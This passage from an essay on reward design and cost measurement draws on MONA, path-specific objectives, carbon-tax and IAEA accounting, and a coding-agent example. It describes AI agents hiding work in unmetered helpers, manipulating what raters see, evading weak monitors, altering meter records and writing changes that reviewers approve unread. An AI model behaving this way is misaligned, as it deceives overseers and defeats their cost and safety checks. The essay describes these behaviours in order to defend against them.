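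The approval also has to be independent of results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a fixed model's decisions on the rewritten loan applications, the hidden signals returned. This conflicts with the proposal in *RLHS* to simulate the consequences before collecting a rating. Hindsight can reveal harm nobody foresaw, but it also gives the agent a reason to manipulate what the rater will see.

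It is unclear how well MONA works with a realistic overseer. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with one that had learned from examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Training lasted about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may have learned too little to have much opportunity to cheat.

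### Path-specific objectives

A designer can also choose the routes by which an agent may gain reward. Researchers draw these routes in a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Some points in the diagram are the agent's decisions, and others are the utilities it tries to increase (Carey, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, 2024). Under the test in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021), an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to its reward.

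*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives the example of an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent could push that person into a river. A diagram of this example has arrows from the agent's action to the agent's position and the person's position, and from both positions to the reward.

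An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way for 10 points. A path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the agent's action had no effect on the person's position. The short way then counts as blocked even after a push, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1 point. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent can still take the short way.

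The same idea could apply to hidden costs. The model in the earlier example earned 0.9 points by using 1,000 tokens itself and passing 2,000 tokens of work to an uncounted helper. The designer could instead score the answer the model would have given without the helper. If that answer is wrong, the score falls to −0.1, so the model gains nothing by using the helper, whether to hide work or for sensible reasons.

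A path-specific objective removes the incentive to change something, but the change may still happen as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested such an objective in a simulated recommendation system. It slowed the drift in users' preferences, but even random recommendations caused some drift, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives therefore work best for things that are hard to damage by accident.

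The designer also has to know which arrows belong in the diagram and estimate what would have happened without the agent's influence. Over several steps, experiments alone often can't establish this, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the diagram doesn't show which of two incentives is stronger.

### Measuring to penalise and measuring to observe

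Someone who measures a cost can include it in the optimizer's score or only observe it. A penalty works best when the measurement covers the whole cost, because the optimizer has a reason to move the cost to wherever it isn't measured. A partial measurement can still be useful for observation, as in Zou's study of air pollution, where cities had much less reason to look clean to the satellites than to the monitoring stations.

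Farquhar and colleagues, the MONA researchers, compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which can leave resistant bacteria to multiply. They advise against such training when even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable.

Observation can also put some pressure on an optimizer if people act on what they see. Suppose 10 of 100 versions of a model misbehave, and a monitor catches 8 of them. If the developer discards those 8, only 2 of the remaining 92 misbehave, so the monitor has been useful. But if the developer keeps making new versions from the ones that pass, the remaining misbehaviour will increasingly be the kind the monitor can't detect.

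A breakdown of a company's compute can be published just for information and later become the basis for a penalty. Once a limit depends on the breakdown, auditors need other evidence of what the company is doing, and they can rely on that evidence more if the limit doesn't also depend on it.

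## How should one choose where to measure?

Someone has to decide where to put the meter, whether the measurement is used for a penalty or only for an audit. A useful first step is to map how people use the resource. Each point is a place or a party, and each arrow shows the resource, or something made with it, moving from one point to the next. A route is any path along the arrows from the source to whoever gets the benefit.

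The readings of several meters add up to the whole cost when every route crosses exactly one meter, which is called the covering condition. Costs on a route with no meter are left out of the total, and costs on a route with two meters are counted twice.

### A map with four points

The factory example needs only four points: a coal merchant, the factory, the metal supplier across the river, and the customers. The merchant sells coal to the factory and to the supplier. The supplier sells some metal to the factory and some directly to customers. Suppose the three possible routes use 100 tonnes of coal in all:

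- merchant → factory → customers: 60 tonnes
- merchant → supplier → factory → customers: 30 tonnes
- merchant → supplier → customers: 10 tonnes

After a furnace burns the coal, the tonnage stays with the goods along the route as a record of how much coal it took to make them. If route r carries xᵣ tons and has nᵣ meters, the readings add up to Σ nᵣ·xᵣ, while the true total is Σ xᵣ. The two sums agree for every possible division of the work only if each nᵣ is 1.

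Now the owner moves 20 tonnes' worth of smelting to the supplier, which burns just as much coal for it.

| What the meters record | Before | After | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal reaching the factory | 60 | 40 | Misses the supplier's coal |
| Goods leaving the factory | 90 | 90 | Misses the supplier's direct sales |
| Coal reaching the supplier, and goods leaving the factory | 130 | 150 | Counts metal sold to the factory twice |
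| Coal reaching the factory, and coal reaching the supplier | 100 | 100 | None |

A tax based on the first meter rewards a move that saves nothing, while one based on the third pair penalises a move that does no extra harm.

Metering everything that reaches the customers would also satisfy the condition, but someone would have to work out how much coal went into each item, whereas the merchant only has to weigh the coal. The condition works best where the measured quantity has a known relation to the cost. The length of a subagent's output is a poor measure of the tokens it processed, because it can read 50,000 tokens and return a summary of 500. A token meter therefore belongs where the model processes the tokens.

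The map also needs a separate set of arrows for each period, because a daytime reading misses a furnace that runs at night. The condition is only as reliable as the map, since a route that nobody drew usually has no meter on it.

### A carbon tax on fuel

*The Design of a Carbon Tax* (Metcalf and Weisbach, 2009) proposed a tax on greenhouse gases for the United States. A given amount of a fossil fuel releases the same amount of carbon wherever and whenever someone burns it, so the government can tax the fuel instead of the exhaust, which means measuring at far fewer places. The country had 247 million registered motor vehicles but only 146 working oil refineries. It had 1,438 coal mines, and the 500 largest gas operators produced more than 93 percent of its natural gas.

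Metcalf and Weisbach estimated that fewer than 3,000 collection points could cover 80 percent of US emissions. Adding sources such as cement plants, steel mills and landfills would bring coverage close to 90 percent at a modest extra cost. Their figures are for 2006, but the 2014 shares in Metcalf's *Carbon Tax* (2019) imply that burning fossil fuels for energy still produced about 77 percent of emissions.

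The proposal also has to deal with oil that would be taxed more often than it should be. Refineries often swap stock with each other. If every transfer triggered the tax, the government would tax a swapped barrel at the swap and again at its final sale, so the proposal exempts swaps. Some oil becomes asphalt and never burns, so it needs an exemption or a credit.

Carbon is harder to tax on imports, because the government would have to know how a foreign mill made its steel. Metcalf and Weisbach would assume average emissions and let each firm prove that its own are lower. If the average is 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, a mill that emits 1.5 has a reason to disclose its emissions, while one that emits 3 will not disclose them and will pay tax on only 2. The rule therefore reduces the emissions that escape the tax but doesn't eliminate them.

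### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its accounting system divides nuclear sites into material balance areas. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* explains that an operator must be able to measure everything that enters or leaves an area and take stock of everything inside it. The operator reports what crosses the boundary but doesn't have to report most movements within it.

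At the end of each period, the operator calculates the material unaccounted for:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock at the end. If a fuel plant starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 300 and ships 280, it should have 520. If it finds 518, then 2 kilograms are unaccounted for.

A balance can reveal a loss through a route nobody had identified, because the lost material is missing from the remaining stock. Metcalf and Weisbach similarly suggest taxing any gas that enters a pipeline and doesn't come out.

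The weakness is measurement error. The IAEA expects an error in the balance of about 0.3 percent at a uranium fuel plant, 1 percent at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 25 percent at a separate waste store. With a 1 percent error, a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year couldn't distinguish a loss of 50 kilograms from ordinary error. The handbook therefore doesn't treat unaccounted material as by itself a sign of diversion.

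When one area ships material to another, both measure it. If the shipper records 100 kilograms and the receiver finds 95, someone has to explain the difference. The IAEA compares the two readings instead of adding them, so the material isn't counted twice.

### A prize for compressing Wikipedia

The Hutter Prize, also called the *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, rewards programs that compress a one-gigabyte extract of Wikipedia. The score includes the size of the decompressor, because otherwise anyone could win with an empty compressed file and a one-gigabyte decompressor that contains the text. In 2017, when the contest used a smaller extract, the winning entry totaled 15,284,944 bytes, of which the decompressor took up 42,448, or 0.3 percent. The decompressor might have been far larger if its size hadn't counted.

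The prize's rules also prevent several other ways of hiding costs. Programs can't use dictionaries, other files or the network, and the length of any command-line options counts toward the total. Entrants must also submit the compressor, whose size counts too, and every program has to finish in about 49 hours on the organisers' test machine.

If the decompressor is a separate program from the compressor, its size counts twice. *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the contest's FAQ, explains why. Suppose a compressed file takes up 100 megabytes. An entrant could hide it inside the decompressor and submit a dummy compressor that produces an empty file. If the decompressor counted only once, the total would still be about 100 megabytes, and the entrant would have avoided submitting a working compressor. Counting it twice raises the total to about 200 megabytes. The covering condition is for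 measuring a total, and a designer can reasonably break it to discourage one particular route.

### Keeping the readings honest

A well-placed meter is useless if the optimizer can change its readings. The IAEA uses seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras that record while inspectors are away. In software, the counter can run in a separate program, and the agent should have no permission to alter its records. These safeguards require extra equipment and cause false alarms. A broken seal doesn't prove that material is missing, so inspectors may have to measure the contents again.

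The measurement should also cover the whole period and every call. Some benchmarks missed work because they timed only one stream, or timed a whole batch rather than each call. Frequent measurement can slow down the system being measured, so a designer may prefer to measure a sample. The sample should be random, since Zou's study of air pollution suggests that people pollute more on days when they know the monitors are off.

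Each job should count against whoever started it:

total cost of a job = its own cost + the total cost of every job it started

A carbon tax doesn't need this rule because refineries pass the tax on to drivers in the price of fuel. Metcalf and Weisbach note that this can fail in regulated electricity markets, where the regulator may not let a power company raise its prices. A subagent has no prices to raise, so the company has to charge the subagent's cost to the lead agent in its accounts. This is awkward when agents share work. If one agent builds a search index for $20 and nine others use it, charging the first agent the full $20 gives it a reason not to build the index.

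Measuring two quantities can expose a substitution that measuring only one would miss. For enriched uranium, operators report both the total weight and the weight of the isotopes that can sustain a chain reaction. If someone replaced 100 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 percent with the same weight of natural uranium, the total would stay the same, but the weight of those isotopes would fall from 4 kilograms to 0.7.

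The two measures are difficult to combine in one score. The organisers of the Hutter Prize considered a theoretical exchange rate of one bit for every doubling of running time. A program that took 30 days instead of one second would then lose only 21 bits, less than 3 bytes. They set a time limit instead, which avoids choosing an exchange rate.

Physical limits provide another check where they are known. The minimum time for multiplying two matrices on a given chip is easy to calculate, but nobody can prove a useful minimum for the compressed size of the Wikipedia extract. One old estimate of human ability implies about 75 megabytes, and the record in July 2026 was about 100 megabytes. A claim of 60 megabytes would deserve a close look, but it might be true.

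At least one informative measure should stay out of the reward so that auditors can use it to check the others. The drawback is that this measure then can't directly improve the optimizer's behavior.

Finally, the rules need revision as new routes appear. Metcalf and Weisbach would let an expert agency adjust the tax rate. They think it matters little whether the agency does this every year or every five years, because a company planning a power plant looks fifty years ahead. An AI developer may train a new model every few months, so its penalties need more frequent review. But frequent changes make results hard to compare, since a lower cost may come from the new rule instead of the new model.

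### When is another measurement worth having?

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gave a precise answer for employment contracts. An employer sees a result x and could also see a second signal y. The worker's effort, a, affects how likely each result is. Holmstrom proved that using y makes a better contract possible if and only if y contains information about effort that x doesn't already contain. This is the informativeness principle. In symbols, y is worthless when the probability of seeing x and y together has the form

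f(x, y; a) = g(x, y)·h(x; a)

Here effort appears only in h, which doesn't involve y, so once the employer knows x, learning y reveals nothing more about how hard the worker tried.

In Holmstrom's example, a repairer's pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. Sometimes the machine breaks down because of a part the repairer doesn't look after. Knowing which part failed helps the employer, even though the repairer has no influence over the other part, because the contract can then pay more when the breakdown wasn't the repairer's fault. A second report that copies the running time with random typing errors wouldn't help.

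*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes the principle as widely believed to be the most robust result in its field, but a designer of penalties still has to apply it carefully, for four reasons.

First, Holmstrom assumes that the signal is free. The theorem shows whether a signal has any value, but not how much. To save money, an employer can check at random or only after bad results. To catch cost shifting, the employer should check surprisingly good results instead, since the purpose of shifting a cost is to make the reading look good.

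Second, the theorem allows any contract, however complicated. Holmstrom notes that an informative signal may not help if the employer can use only simple formulas. A penalty with one fixed weight is a simple formula, so this caveat applies to it.

Third, the gain from monitoring in Holmstrom's model comes from protecting a cautious worker against bad luck. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring brings no gain when the worker is indifferent to risk, and a model trained to maximise its average reward is roughly indifferent to risk. But in their setting, pay can depend on the full result. When part of the true cost is missing from the score, a measurement that reveals that part is valuable even if the optimizer is indifferent to risk.

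Fourth, the worker in the model chooses only how hard to work, but an optimizer may be able to change y directly. If it can, y may stop being informative as soon as it affects the reward, so it can make sense to leave a good measure out of the reward even though the principle seems to recommend including it. Holmström's 2016 prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes the later move from this narrow model to multitask models and to incentives other than money.

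### When to leave a gap

Metcalf and Weisbach would extend their tax until the benefit of extending it a little further equals the extra cost of running the tax. By the same rule, the company should leave a tool unmetered if agents move about $400 of work a year to it and a meter would cost $2,000 a year.

Some gaps are safe because the optimizer would lose more than it gained by using them. The two-site company would keep all its work at the metered site if moving even the first unit cost more than the penalty. Other gaps are harmless even when the optimizer uses them. For example, the IAEA lets operators subtract nuclear material from their stock if they have measured it and disposed of it in a form unsuitable for further nuclear use. Adding up expenses in a script instead of a model's context is also harmless, because it takes far less compute.

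A designer can sometimes limit a cost without measuring it. Metcalf and Weisbach doubt that the government could realistically tax the methane that escapes from gas fields, so they suggest requiring certain equipment or methods instead.

An acceptable gap may not stay acceptable. In the two-site example, doubling the penalty weight from 1 to 2 doubled the amount of work the company moved. The designer should recheck known gaps before raising a weight or switching to a more capable model.

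### Applying the rules to a coding agent

Suppose a company trains an agent to repair its software. The agent can run tools, start subagents and leave unfinished work for human reviewers. The benefit is a working repair, and the cost includes computing, outside services and people's time.

The company can measure most of the computing at two points. It can send every model call through one gateway that holds the only key to the model provider, so that the same meter records calls from the lead agent, its subagents and its scripts. The computer that hosts the tools can record the time they use. If the company adds up the dollar cost of the model calls, it shouldn't add a separate charge for their tokens, because the dollar cost already includes them.

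Neither the agent nor its subagents should be able to edit these records. Every call should include the number of the original task, and the gateway should reject calls without one. Recording should continue until the last job has finished, since a background job can keep running after the agent gives its final answer.

The next problem is the reviewers. Compare two versions of the agent, with a reviewer's time valued at $1 a minute:

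| Cost per repair | Careful version | Hasty version |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | $3.00 | $1.50 |
| Tests and other computing | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Review | $10.00 | $25.00 |
| Total | $14.00 | $26.70 |

A penalty on model calls alone favours the hasty version. The measured cost falls by $1.50 and the other costs rise by $14.20, a leakage rate of nearly 950 percent. Adding the computing bill makes the hasty version look even better, because that version skips tests.

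Charging for the minutes each reviewer spends would fix this example, but the agent could then learn to write changes that look so harmless that reviewers approve them without reading them properly. It would be safer to choose a tenth of the tasks at random, have a reviewer work through a fixed checklist on each, and charge the agent ten times the cost of that review. If a 10-minute review costs $10, the agent is charged $100 on one task in ten, which averages $10 per task. The charge is noisy, so training may need more examples, but the agent can't tell which repairs will get the full review.

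The company should also run tests that the agent can't see and charge the agent the average cost of repairing a fault for each failure. The agent then has a reason to run its own tests, even though it pays for the computing they use.

Comparing the gateway's total with the provider's monthly invoice can reveal missing records. So can comparing an agent's output with the provider's fastest speed. If that speed is 200 tokens a second, a single chain can produce at most 12,000 tokens a minute, so when an agent has written 50,000 in a minute, the record should show several agents at work.

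Traffic to other people's websites is hard to price, and a small amount does little harm. A limit on the number of requests is enough there. The company would then record and penalise the following:

| What to record | Where | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of all model calls, including subagents' | Gateway | Penalise |
| Computing time for tools and background jobs | Host computer | Penalise at cost |
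| Fees for other outside services | Invoices, by task number | Penalise |
| Review time on a random tenth of tasks | Fixed checklist | Penalise at ten times the cost |
| Failures on hidden tests | A machine the agent can't reach | Penalise at the average cost of a repair |
| Requests to outside websites | Network exit | Limit |
| Waiting time | From request to finished repair | Penalise only if someone is waiting |
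| Tokens and number of subagents | Gateway | Compare with the bill and the waiting time |
| Everything the agent did and wrote | Storage the agent can't change | Audit only |
| Faults that appear within 30 days | The company's fault reports | Audit, and use to update the charge for failures |
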